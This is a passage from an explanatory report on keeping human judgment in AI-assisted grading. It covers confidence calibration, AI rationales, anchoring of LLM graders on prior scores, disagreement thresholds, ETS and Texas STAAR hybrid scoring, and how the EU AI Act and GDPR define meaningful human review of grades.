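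The confidence figures also bunched near the top of the scale. Across the first two methods in the table, 86 per cent exceeded 0.8, and fewer than 1 per cent fell below 0.2. A teacher would naturally read 0.8 as a strong endorsement, although it may be among the lowest figures a particular model produces. A display could avoid this by showing how the figure compares with the model's confidence in the rest of the class's answers.

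Developers can correct a model's overconfidence if they have some answers a teacher has already graded. *CHiLLER* uses temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw score for each possible mark by a constant before turning the scores into probabilities. The developer chooses the constant that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy on the graded answers. With two possible marks whose raw scores differ by 2, the favoured mark has a probability of 88 per cent. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 73 per cent without changing which mark the model proposes.

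A correction that works on last year's exam may not work on this year's. Raikote, Randl and colleagues, in *CHiL(L)Grader*, warn that models become less reliable as a curriculum changes. Bexte, Horbach and colleagues (2024), in *Scoring with Confidence?*, found that the confidence level at which a score could be trusted varied between exam questions, even with older scoring methods that compared answers by similarity.

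Calibration can also be good on average but poor for particular students. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found that automated scoring agreed less well with human marks on middling answers than on very good or very bad ones. Suppose an assistant labels 100 scores "80 per cent sure", and is right on 54 of the 60 very good or very bad answers and 26 of the 40 middling ones. The label is correct overall, but students who give middling answers get a wrong mark 35 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the others.

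Yang and colleagues report that Pensieve's high-confidence grades matched instructors' grades 95.4 per cent of the time, ranging from 93.5 per cent in mathematics to 97.5 per cent in chemistry. That is much better than the open models did, but about one high-confidence grade in 22 still differed from the instructor's. The researchers do not say whether the instructors had already seen the AI's grade, which would have made agreement more likely, and they give no figures for medium or low confidence. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) reports a similar pattern in olympiad papers. High-confidence scores were closer to the official marks on average, but some still differed, so the study recommends that examiners check scores before accepting them.

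### Highlights, rationales and rubric judgments

Some software highlights words to show roughly how much each contributed to the score. It can estimate this by, for example, removing words and measuring how the score changes. *XAI as Compliance and Design Strategy for Automated Grading Systems* (2026) assesses two common techniques of this kind, SHAP and LIME, for use in grading. Such highlights might reveal that a model gives higher scores to answers containing "because", whether or not a real explanation follows. That would help in choosing a model, but it doesn't help a teacher decide whether one student's explanation is sound.

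Other software has a language model cite a passage as evidence for a judgment. *CoGrader* requires every AI comment to include an excerpt from the student's report, to discourage instructors from accepting comments passively. An instructor can check that the student wrote the words and that they support the comment. But the excerpt doesn't show what the model overlooked. If the student contradicts the excerpt two pages later, the excerpt draws the instructor's attention away from the contradiction.

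A written rationale can cover more, including what an answer lacks. It is most useful when it makes claims a teacher can check. "The second paragraph defines inflation as a rise in one price" is easy to check, but "shows a developing grasp of the concept" could accompany almost any mark.

A rationale may also have little to do with how the AI reached the score. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (Xiao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system, tested with graders, in which a fast component predicts the score without producing any text. A slower component writes the explanation and takes over the scoring only when the fast one has low confidence. When confidence is high, the explanation therefore comes from a component that did not choose the score. The slower component was also much worse at scoring a standard collection of American essays, with an average kappa of 0.57 compared with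 0.72 for the fast one, although the two were almost equal on the Chinese students' essays used in the experiment.

The reasons human graders give may not be what led to their scores either. Talsania, Shah and Dhage (2026), in *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility*, studied 400 records in which expert tutors had marked essays and cited passages as evidence. When they tried to reconstruct the tutors' scores from these records, deleting cited passages made little difference. They take this as a sign that tutors decide first and find evidence afterwards. That may well be true, but the test is weak because their formula gives every passage cited for a criterion the same value and averages them, so deleting one of several passages cannot change the result.

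The remaining option is to show a judgment on each rubric item but no total, as FeedbackWriter did in the Michigan economics course. The software usually prompts the model separately for each criterion. Without a total, the grader has no single number to anchor on, and a narrow question, such as whether the student named a substitute good, is easier to check than a mark of 14. But graders can still add up the items, and each pre-filled answer may be a small anchor itself.

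Judgments on separate criteria also expose disagreements that a total would hide. Uma, Ghosh and Mustaqim (2026), in *Smarter Together*, watched primary school mathematics teachers in Singapore mark the same answers. Two teachers each deducted one mark from an answer, one because it lacked units and the other because it lacked units and was written incorrectly. Their totals matched until another student included the units but still wrote the answer incorrectly. The first teacher then gave full marks, which a senior teacher ruled was wrong.

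However, splitting a score into many parts creates more places for errors. If a model judges each of ten criteria correctly 90 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right on only 35 per cent of scripts. On most of the others it makes only one or two errors, which a grader confirming a long list of mostly correct judgments could easily miss.

*CoGrader* lets instructors label a simple criterion "Auto Grade" if they are content to rely on the AI, and a subjective one "Score Reference" if they intend to judge it themselves. But its list of reports shows the AI's average scores first, and instructors have to click "Show Details" to see the score and comment for each criterion. They can form an impression from the average before they see any evidence for it.

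### How graders responded

Xiao and colleagues tested the score, confidence and explanation together on 50 English essays by Chinese high-school students, marked out of 20. Ten university students training to be teachers and five experienced English teachers first marked the essays alone, then saw the system's output and could revise their marks. The researchers compared the results with the marks experienced teachers had originally given.

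| Grader | Kappa alone | Kappa after seeing the AI's output |
|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| AI system | 0.73 | – |

The trainees' improvement was statistically significant. Xiao and colleagues say it raised them to expert level, because their assisted marks did not differ significantly from the experienced teachers' unaided marks. But with so few graders, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The trainees also remained less accurate than the AI, so on average they would have done better to copy its scores.

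The experienced teachers ended up more accurate than the AI, which suggests they contributed something of their own. Their improvement was not statistically significant, but the reported figures match a test that treats the earlier and later marks as coming from different people. A test that compared each teacher with their own earlier marks might have given a clearer answer.

The experiment cannot show whether the confidence figures or explanations contributed to these results, because everyone saw them together with the score. No group reviewed its marks a second time without the AI, and a second review alone might have improved them. The experienced teachers' marks also became more alike, but seeing the same suggested scores would have that effect even if the scores were wrong.

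Those teachers rated the helpfulness of the confidence figures 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for the explanations and 4.6 for the scores. They also reported that the system saved time. But every teacher had already read each essay before seeing the AI's output, so the experiment did not measure how long it takes to grade an unread essay with the AI's help.

Essays that the AI graded with low confidence were also harder for people to grade. Where its confidence was below 0.2, kappa was 0.68 for the experienced teachers and 0.57 for the trainees, each about 0.09 below that group's assisted average. Low confidence may mean that the model has misinterpreted a clear answer, or that the answer is a borderline case on which good graders would disagree. *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) combines signals from the model with a separate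 estimate of the uncertainty in the data, which could help distinguish the two cases. A teacher can correct a misinterpretation by reading the answer, but a borderline case may need a second opinion.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2025) compared educators who received AI-written rationales, highlights of important words or no AI support. According to Claire Labs' summary, *The impact of GenAI explanations on educators' grading and feedback practices*, educators who saw rationales wrote significantly better feedback than the other groups and were more satisfied, but their grading was not significantly more accurate. A rationale contains sentences that a teacher can adapt for the student, so it could improve the feedback without improving the teacher's judgment of the work.

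Another 2025 study, *Can AI Support Human Grading?* by Li, Raković and colleagues, examined word highlighting and confidence in short-answer scoring. *The X-AIssessment Assistant* (Keulemans, Meller and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that educators get little from a numerical confidence figure alone. The experienced teachers in Xiao's experiment rated the AI's confidence figure very highly, but they saw it beside an explanation.

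Keulemans and colleagues built a prototype for marking university essays that combines several of these features. GPT-4o writes a short rationale for each criterion, with links to the course materials it used. A coloured graph shows its confidence, and the grader can click to see how the software calculated it and where human judgment matters most. A quality report compares the AI's past scores with human ones. The grader must accept or edit each score separately.

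Seven teaching assistants tried the prototype in a design session, which did not measure their accuracy or speed. Four worried about the workload because the rationales, though short, took a long time to read together. Three thought the AI would save time on referencing style and language, and one said of those scores, "You can almost blindly accept it." They kept this view even after hearing that, according to the quality report, the AI agreed with human graders less on language than on content. This suggests that graders may rely on their own ideas of what computers are good at, even when accurate information about a system's performance is on the screen, though seven people are too few to establish how common this is.

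Uma and colleagues tested how much explanation to show. Their system for primary school mathematics divides marking into small steps, explains each one briefly and labels the result High or Low confidence. In a study with 14 teachers, who averaged 12 years' experience, step-by-step explanations were more diagnostic than summaries, with positive likelihood ratios of 11.5 and 4.6. This ratio divides how often a sign appears when it should by how often it appears when it should not. With so few teachers, a handful of decisions could change these ratios considerably. Two of the three researchers work for Geniebook, an educational technology company.

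Uma and colleagues conclude that software should show more or less of the explanation depending on the AI's confidence. This would reduce the reading that bothered the Belgian assistants. But if high-confidence scores come with the least explanation, teachers have the least help spotting confident mistakes. Uma and colleagues cite earlier work in which 22 per cent of an AI's wrong scores had high confidence.

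### Whether reasons help graders catch errors

The argument for showing reasons is that a teacher can check a reason but not a bare number. If the rationale cites a correct definition in the third paragraph as grounds for credit, the teacher can read that paragraph and see whether the definition is there.

The argument against showing the AI's reasons is that a language model can write a fluent rationale for almost any score. A teacher who finds the rationale convincing may stop examining the student's answer, particularly if checking the rationale takes as long as grading the answer. In Ghana, for example, GPT-4's rationales made evaluators more likely to follow it on some essays, but not necessarily more accurate.

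To settle the matter, researchers have to count separately how often teachers accept right scores and how often they accept wrong ones, because overall accuracy can mislead. Suppose that 80 of 100 suggested scores are right, and that teachers who reject a score always correct it if it was wrong and always replace it with a wrong one if it was right. The figures below are invented for illustration.

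| | Without a rationale | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores accepted | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong scores accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Correct final marks | 74 | 78 |

Showing teachers the AI's rationale leads them to accept more of its scores, both right and wrong. This makes the final marks more accurate only because most of the scores are right. A rationale that helped teachers check the scores would lead them to accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones. If the AI were less accurate, only a rationale of this kind would still be worth showing.

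A trial that Goulas and colleagues registered in September 2025 could measure whether adding an explanation to an AI's suggested grade helps teachers decide whether to accept it. They planned to recruit about 1,500 schoolteachers for a nine-minute online survey in which each would grade several short examples of student work. Some teachers would see no AI suggestion, some would see a suggested grade, and the rest would see the same grade with a brief description of the task and rubric and a one-sentence rationale. The researchers would make some suggestions wrong and record how often teachers accepted the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. They also planned to measure trust, workload and how much teachers' grades varied.

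The registry lists January 2026 as the trial's end date but contains no results. It also describes the random assignment in two ways, as a fresh draw for each example and as three fixed groups of 500 teachers. A fresh draw would allow comparisons within the same teacher, but teachers who had already seen some rationales might then grade differently when they had none. Under either design, the rationale appears only with the information about the task and rubric, so if teachers caught more errors, the trial could not show which of the two had helped them.

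## Flagging disagreement and sending scripts to another reader

When a teacher and an AI mark the same answer separately, a large gap between their marks suggests that at least one of them has made a mistake. Software can use such gaps to pick scripts for a second look. The teacher enters a first mark, the AI scores the answer without access to that mark, and the system compares the two. If the gap is above a set threshold, the system may show the teacher a disagreement prompt, ask for a reread without revealing the AI's score, or send the script to another reader.

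Someone then has to settle the grade. Suppose the teacher gives 11 out of 20, the AI gives 14, and a second reader who has seen neither mark also gives 14. One common rule averages the two human marks to get 12.5. Another replaces the teacher's mark with the second reader's. If the teacher gave 11 because they missed a page, averaging leaves half of that mistake in the grade.

Comparing marks this way requires a person to mark every script, so it saves work only where two people would otherwise have marked each one. In an ordinary class with one teacher, it takes as much time as blind-first grading, plus the time spent on the flagged scripts.

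### Choosing a threshold

A teacher might have a typical error of 1.0 mark and an AI a typical error of 0.8. If their errors are unrelated and neither is harsh or lenient on average, the gap between their marks has a typical size of √(1.0² + 0.8²), or 1.28 marks. If the errors also follow a bell curve, a two-mark threshold flags about 12 per cent of scripts and a one-mark threshold about 43 per cent. When both graders give only whole marks, the wording of the rule also matters, because "more than two marks" flags about 6 per cent of scripts and "two marks or more" flags about 25 per cent.

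If the AI is also one mark too harsh throughout, the two-mark threshold flags about 23 per cent of scripts. The last column of the table shows how often the teacher's mark on a flagged script is further from the reference mark than the AI's.

| AI's severity | Threshold | Scripts flagged, out of 100 | Flagged scripts where the teacher was further off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on average | 2 marks | 12 | 8 |
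| Correct on average | 1 mark | 43 | 27 |
| One mark too harsh | 2 marks | 23 | 8 |
| One mark too harsh | 1 mark | 56 | 19 |

At the two-mark threshold, the harsh AI nearly doubles the number of flags without finding any more scripts where the teacher was further off. A course should therefore correct the AI's severity before setting a threshold. The teacher can mark twenty random scripts blind and add the average gap to all the AI's scores. With errors of this size, twenty scripts would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.6 marks.

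A single correction won't be enough if the AI bunches its marks in the middle, as the models did on British psychology assignments, because the flags would still cluster at both ends of the scale. Matching the AI to one teacher's standard also hides that teacher's severity or leniency. If the teacher is generous, the correction makes the AI equally generous and removes the gap between their marks. Finding out whether the teacher or the AI is off requires marks from other people.

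### Errors that both graders make

No disagreement threshold can catch a mistake that the teacher and the AI share. If both give 14 to a fluent answer that deserves 11, the gap between their marks is zero. In the next table, the typical errors are the same size as before, with no bias, but the teacher's and the AI's errors overlap.

| Correlation between the errors | Scripts flagged at two marks | Chance of a flag when the teacher is three marks off |
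|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 39% |
| 0.8 | 0.1% | 3% |

A low flag rate can mean that both graders are accurate or that they make the same mistakes. Lowering the threshold helps only a little, because it mostly adds scripts with small, harmless differences between the grades. Adding a second AI as a checker may not help much, since models often make the same errors. The remaining safeguard is to have another person read some of the unflagged scripts.

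### Keeping the teacher's mark from the AI

The gap is also misleading if the AI's score depends on the teacher's. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an earlier score influences language models that evaluate text. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they saw only the task, the text and the rubric. In the second, they were also told that the text was a revision, and in the third, they were given an attempt number and a prior score as well. The researchers drew that score at random from the range below 4, so it contained no information about the text. They ran each combination of model, text and condition 100 times at each of four randomness settings, for a total of 192,000 attempted evaluations.

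Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the prompt included the revision note, attempt number and prior score than when it included none of them. Scores fell by an average of 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, while those from Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change. The share of Claude's scores that reached the pass mark of 4 dropped by 22 percentage points.

The researchers found a similar effect in a company's records of messages checked against its rules, for which people had supplied the correct labels. GPT-4.1 re-examined 222 messages that an earlier system had misclassified. It corrected 21.6 per cent of them when the prompt left out the earlier label, but 11.3 per cent when the prompt included it. In a separate set of messages, adding a wrong label to the prompt made GPT-4.1 switch to it from the right one in 17 of 167 cases.

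Warning the model to ignore the earlier score did not reliably help. On one summarisation task, GPT-4.1's scores fell by 0.43 points without a warning, 0.46 with one, and 0.63 when the model had to analyse each criterion before scoring. On the company's messages, however, the warning removed the average loss of accuracy.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the score itself, because the prior score always came with an attempt number and a note that the text was a revision. It also used only low prior scores, AI-written texts and models that are now old. A current model given a teacher's mark might react differently. But withholding the mark does no harm, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving out such irrelevant information where the workflow allows.

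Even a moderate influence of the teacher's mark on the AI's would defeat a disagreement threshold. If the AI moved 30 per cent of the way towards the teacher's mark, the two-mark threshold in the first example would flag under 3 per cent of scripts instead of 12 per cent, although neither the AI nor the teacher had read the answers more accurately. The software should therefore score a clean copy in a fresh session. A scan with ticks and subtotals in the margin reveals the teacher's mark even if the instructions leave it out.

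### E-rater as a check on one human reader

ETS, the American organisation that runs the GRE admissions test for graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater to check human essay scores. E-rater measures features of an essay related to writing skill. *Evaluation of e-rater for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) recommended scoring models for the test's two writing tasks. ETS introduced these models with a threshold of 0.5 on a six-point scale.

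Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe the rule for GRE essays. One person scored the essay, and the system compared that score with e-rater's. If the two were close enough, the human score stood. If not, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores. E-rater's score was never part of the result. The method suited the GRE because e-rater replaced a routine second human reading.

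In an ETS paper, *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) also deliberately biased the checking program to imitate training on a less able group of test takers. The need for extra human readings rose by between 5 and 8 per cent, yet the final writing scores agreed more closely with scores produced entirely by people, probably because more essays ended up with two human scores. So when a disagreement sends the essay to another human reader, a biased checker mainly adds the cost of extra readings. If a prompt instead showed a teacher the biased score, it could pull the teacher's mark in the wrong direction.

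Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017), in *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, argued for replacing the checking rule with a combined human and machine score. If a person gives an essay 4 and e-rater gives it 4.4, the essay keeps its 4 under the checking rule but gets 4.2 under a plain average. Averaging cancels some of the human reader's random error, but it also puts half of any e-rater error into the student's score.

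ETS seems to have moved in this direction. Its *GRE Guide to the Use of Scores* (2025) states that the evaluation of each essay includes an e-rater score, but the guide's account of essay scoring gives neither a threshold nor a formula for combining scores. According to *GRE Scoring*, a page from the test-preparation company Manhattan Review, ETS averages the human and e-rater scores when they closely agree and otherwise averages two human scores.

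### Hybrid scoring of Texas state tests

Texas uses a different rule for its STAAR school tests. A scoring engine marks every written answer in English, and the state then sends some answers to people, either because the engine's mark is uncertain, because the answer is unusual, or at random. The state doesn't choose them by comparing human and machine marks, because most answers have no human mark.

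The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) requires at least 25 per cent of answers to go to human scorers. When a person scores an answer, the human score is final. People score all tests taken in Spanish. The agency distinguishes its scoring engine from generative AI such as ChatGPT. According to The Austin Chronicle, the engine is trained on about 3,000 essays that people have already scored.

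The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million answers on reading and writing tests. These are the shares that went to people:

| Reason for human scoring | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | 926,506 | 9.6% |
| Low confidence in the engine's score | 1,588,547 | 16.4% |
| Unusual answer or score | 222,471 | 2.3% |
| Total | 2,737,524 | 28.2% |

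The engine's confidence figure estimates how likely its score is to match a final human score. Answers whose confidence falls in the lowest tenth go to people. In practice, more than a tenth went to people because the state retrained the engine during the testing period, and both versions could flag answers. The engine agreed less well with people on the flagged answers, which suggests that its confidence figure is informative.

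Human scorers do not see the engine's score. Two people read each essay sent for human scoring, and if their scores differ by more than one point on either the ideas or the language, an expert decides. A quarter of short answers get a second reader, and any difference goes to an expert.

The engine also gives some answers zero without sending them to anyone, including essays that have fewer than nine words or are mostly copied from the test. In third grade, where pupils are about eight or nine, 9.6 per cent of essays were too short and another 5.4 per cent were mostly copied. Simple rules can correctly identify most of these essays, but a misapplied rule would produce a zero that no person had checked.

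The random check lets Texas measure how the engine performs on ordinary answers, which confidence flags cannot do. Slight harshness that no one could see in one script becomes obvious across the tens of thousands of randomly selected answers to each question. The state compares human and engine scores daily. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine doesn't match human scoring well enough. In spring 2024, every question met the agency's standards on the random sample. One standard allows the engine's average score to differ from the human average by up to 0.15 standard deviations, so a small bias can still pass.

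Giving only some answers a second reading may be unfair. *The Quest for Consistency*, by the test-scoring company Measurement Inc., describes two students whose answers are of similar quality. One answer is among the 20 per cent that get two readers, who give it 0 and 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. A student outside that group has no such chance to have a harsh first score corrected. Using confidence flags to choose answers for a second reading is easier to justify than choosing at random, because the flagged answers seem to need it, but a student whose answer the engine confidently misjudges still gets no second reading.

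Districts and parents can ask for a human rescore, for a fee that the state waives if the score changes. Menchaca (2026) reports in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* that requests on reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores. The engine had given 58 per cent of those original scores, and people had given the rest.

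Those figures don't show whether the engine or people score more accurately. If people still score little more than a quarter of answers, as in 2024, then human scores made up a larger share of the corrections than of all the scores. But people receive the hardest answers, and districts choose which scores to challenge. A district that picks out surprisingly low scores will see many of them rise on a second reading, whoever gave them first. Menchaca reports that under 0.5 per cent of all open-ended reading answers changed, but this isn't an error rate, because nobody rescored most of them.

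Score increases concentrated in one grade would be more worrying. According to the Texas teachers' association ATPE's *STAAR rescoring issue highlights need to slow down, get testing bill right*, about 35 per cent of rescored tests came back higher in one round of reviews, but the share among third-grade tests was 85 per cent in Dallas and 70 per cent statewide at that point. Districts chose which tests to challenge, which could explain some of this. Scoring could also have been too harsh on the third-grade questions, in which case everyone's scores would need correcting, not only those that districts challenged.

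A September 2026 correction, separate from these rescores, gave about 27,200 students extra credit on reading tests, but the engine had graded none of the answers involved, according to Menchaca (2026) in *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase*.

Texas still used hybrid scoring in October 2026. The agency estimates that scoring everything by hand would require four to five times as many people and cost $15 million to $20 million more a year. David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the greater danger is in monitoring the engine over time, because "people stop checking."

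### What a disagreement prompt should ask

The design of a disagreement prompt can make keeping a mark easier or harder than changing it. Some designs ask for a reason only when the grader departs from the AI, like the untested rule that Fogliato and colleagues proposed for radiology. A teacher who gave a script 11 when the AI gave it 14 then has to write a sentence to keep the 11, but can accept the 14 with one click. This difference could lower the override rate without making any marks more accurate.

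Asking for a reason either way removes that imbalance and leaves a record for a later reviewer. If each reason took a minute, the two-mark threshold would add about 12 minutes per 100 scripts and the one-mark threshold about 43. A hurried grader can still type "meets the rubric" every time, but asking them to select the passage they based the mark on would at least require them to open the answer.

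If the teacher and the AI both mark each criterion, the prompt can show which criterion they disagree on. A teacher who sees that most of the three-mark gap comes from "use of evidence" can recheck that criterion. But each extra criterion adds another chance of a flag. If each of five criteria independently produced a flag on 5 per cent of scripts, 23 per cent of scripts would have at least one. The closest evidence for this design is the peer-review trial, but its reviewers had new facts to consider, not just a criterion to recheck.

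A prompt could also hide the direction of the gap, telling the teacher only that the two marks differ by more than two. The teacher would reread the answer without a number to move towards. This works poorly if the teacher can guess the direction, either because they know the AI is usually strict or because their own mark is so near the top of the scale that the AI's can only be lower. The English exam-board studies, which hid the earlier mark, are only indirect evidence for this approach because they used a different examiner for the second marking. A teacher rereading a script they have already marked may just repeat the first mark.

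None of the experiments described here compared these four prompts in grading. Until someone does, the safest prompt to send back to the same teacher seems to be one that gives a reason either way and ties it to a particular rubric line.

Any design can fail through alert fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to warnings after too many have proved unimportant. AlGhamdi's system flagged 46 of 60 exam papers, which gives a lecturer little idea where to look first. In Ghana, the evaluators' first marks differed from GPT-4's on nearly two-thirds of essays, and the evaluators usually kept their own marks. They may often have been right, but a teacher who dismisses most prompts for good reasons could start dismissing the rest without reading them.

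The threshold should therefore depend partly on how many scripts the staff can reread carefully. If they have time to reread ten scripts per 100, a rule that flags 43 will lead them to click through the flags quickly. A course could also flag scripts where the two marks lead to different grades, because a one-mark gap across the pass line can matter more to a student than a three-mark gap in the middle of a grade band. Sending flagged scripts to another reader reduces interruptions for the first grader, although the second reader can also tire of scripts that turn out to need no change.

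### Giving each script to a person or to the AI

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found that in radiology it is usually better for either a person or an AI to judge a case than for both to do so, as flagging assumes they should. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from past patients, using the image alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined assessments of five experienced chest radiologists.

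The AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They moved towards the AI's answers, which helped when the AI was highly confident and hurt when it was uncertain. Assistance also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were confident. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their assessments.

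Agarwal and colleagues blame two errors by the radiologists, who tended to give the AI too little weight and to double-count the evidence it shared with their own reading. In their model, underweighting the AI only reduces the benefit of assistance, but double-counting can make assistance harmful.

The researchers then calculated who should handle each case, given the AI's prediction, the accuracy of each method and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who could not see its prediction. If radiologists had combined the information correctly, many more cases would have gone to radiologists assisted by the AI, so training might change who should handle each case.

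The same approach in grading would let the AI settle the scripts on which it is most reliable and have teachers mark the rest without seeing its scores. Texas does something close to this. The radiology result also favours sending a flagged script to a new reader over showing the first teacher the AI's score. The teacher and the AI have read the same answer, so a teacher who sees the AI's score faces the same problem of overlapping evidence as the radiologists. A new reader who sees neither mark avoids this problem.

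The case for dividing scripts is weaker in grading for several reasons. A grading assistant may not outperform most teachers on open-ended work, and the confidence figures from the open models that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues tested were poor at identifying errors. The teacher may also know things the AI does not, such as which steps of a proof the course allowed students to skip.

Dividing the scripts also means that some students get a grade without anyone reading their work. That may be acceptable for a weekly quiz that students can easily challenge, but much less so for a final exam. Even if the AI is accurate enough, it must apply the same standard as the teachers. If the AI is one mark too harsh, every student in its group loses a mark, and no disagreement prompt will appear because there is no human mark to compare with the AI's. A department that divides scripts therefore needs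 teachers to mark a random sample of the AI's share without seeing its scores.

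## What law and exam regulators count as human control of a grade

A department that lets teachers approve an AI's suggested scores has to know whether the law would treat the result as a human decision. It can use training records and an override button to show that a teacher had the power to change a grade, but it needs evidence of what the teacher did to show that they assessed the student's work. The EU's AI Act is mainly about the power to change a grade, while data protection regulators also ask whether the person exercised any judgment.

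### Grading under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lists certain uses of AI as high-risk. These uses are legal, but they carry extra duties for the companies that provide the systems and for the organisations that use them. The list includes evaluating learning outcomes in education and vocational training. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May, limit this to assessments that count towards a grade or qualification. These are some of their examples:

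| What the tool does | Classification in the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests, quizzes or exams that count towards a final evaluation | High-risk |
| Writes progress reports with grades, which the teacher uses in deciding the final grade | High-risk |
| Gives students pronunciation feedback that teachers do not use for grades | Not high-risk |
| Calculates an average from a student's existing marks | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
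| Flags unusual patterns in a teacher's finished grading | Exempt, if a person reviews the flags |

A company cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a teacher to approve every grade. The Commission reasons that human involvement does not change what a system is for. In *Not all AI in assessment is high risk*, the e-Assessment Association, an industry body, objects to this broad classification. It wants the final guidelines to draw on the experience of organisations that already run digital assessments.

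Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, including this year's amendments). Providers must enable these people to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or ignore that output in any particular case, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (AGORA, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024).

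A grading company could show compliance with a manual that reports the model's error rates and warns against over-reliance, and an interface that lets teachers change any score. A school could add training records and a written policy that graders may overrule the AI. None of this would show that a grader had ever caught a wrong score. Article 14 therefore tests the reviewer's formal power and, to some extent, their knowledge. A regulator might read "effectively" more strictly and ask how often graders correct errors, but the article sets no such measure. Awareness may not help much, since the Greek teachers were sceptical of AI grading and still left much of a harsh error uncorrected.

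Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The article has no equivalent rule for grading, so it does not require blind-first grading or a second reader.

The duties for listed uses, including grading, apply from 2 December 2027. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). EU law presumes that a system complies if it meets these standards. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management, so grading companies still have no official standard for human oversight.

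### Tools that check finished grading

Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a listed system that does not materially influence decisions. One of its four conditions covers tools that detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a tool that checks a teacher's grading for anomalies.

In the draft guidelines' version of this example, an instructor who has consistently given high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low grades to a group of students who completed it in the same way. The tool flags the change, and a person investigates and decides whether to adjust the grades. The tool is allowed to compare finished grades with earlier ones but not to propose a new assessment.

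The order of human and AI marking therefore matters, but marking first does not by itself make the software exempt. Suppose a teacher records an 11 and the software then shows the AI's 14. The 14 is a new assessment of the same answer. Another condition exempts tools that improve finished human work, but only if the AI does not offer a materially different result. On this reading, software that suggests a score is still high-risk even if it hides that score until the teacher has marked. A tool that only pointed out mistakes in adding up the teacher's marks would probably be exempt.

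A prompt that tells the teacher the AI disagrees with a mark but hides the AI's score is harder to classify. The teacher sees no alternative mark, but the AI has to assess the answer to find the disagreement. The European Commission also wants an exempt tool to give the reviewer information about a discrepancy, and a message saying only that two marks differ gives very little. The draft guidelines call for a narrow reading of the exemptions, so a provider would be taking a risk by relying on one here.

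A tool loses its exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The draft guidelines exempt the tool that studies instructors' grading patterns, but not one that evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics while checking their hiring decisions. A grading checker marketed for staff appraisals would therefore probably lose the exemption.

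Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. Good evidence would include a description of the tool's purpose, time records showing that teachers had finished grading before it ran, and notes on how someone investigated each flag. The exemption depends mainly on what the tool is for, but the Commission also expects the human review to be "meaningful and comprehensive", so how people carry out the review matters too.

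### When a grade counts as solely automated

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies to decisions about individuals regardless of how the AI Act classifies the software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions exist for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent, and all of them require safeguards. A final exam mark that determines whether a student graduates would plausibly have a significant effect, whereas a practice quiz mark probably would not.

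A teacher's signature is not enough to make a grade a human decision. The Dutch data protection authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) quotes European guidelines under which an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by "fabricating human involvement". Spain's regulator, the AEPD, explains in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that the reviewer needs the "authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record the degree and stage of human involvement in its data protection risk assessment.

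For a grade, the most relevant data is the student's answer. A teacher who reads only the AI's report may have the authority and competence to change the mark, but has not considered what the student wrote. The test therefore covers what the teacher does as well as what they have the formal power to do. A university could support its case by recording who opened each script, what they marked on it and why they kept or changed the suggested score. A log showing only that the file was open would be weaker evidence, because the teacher might not have read it.

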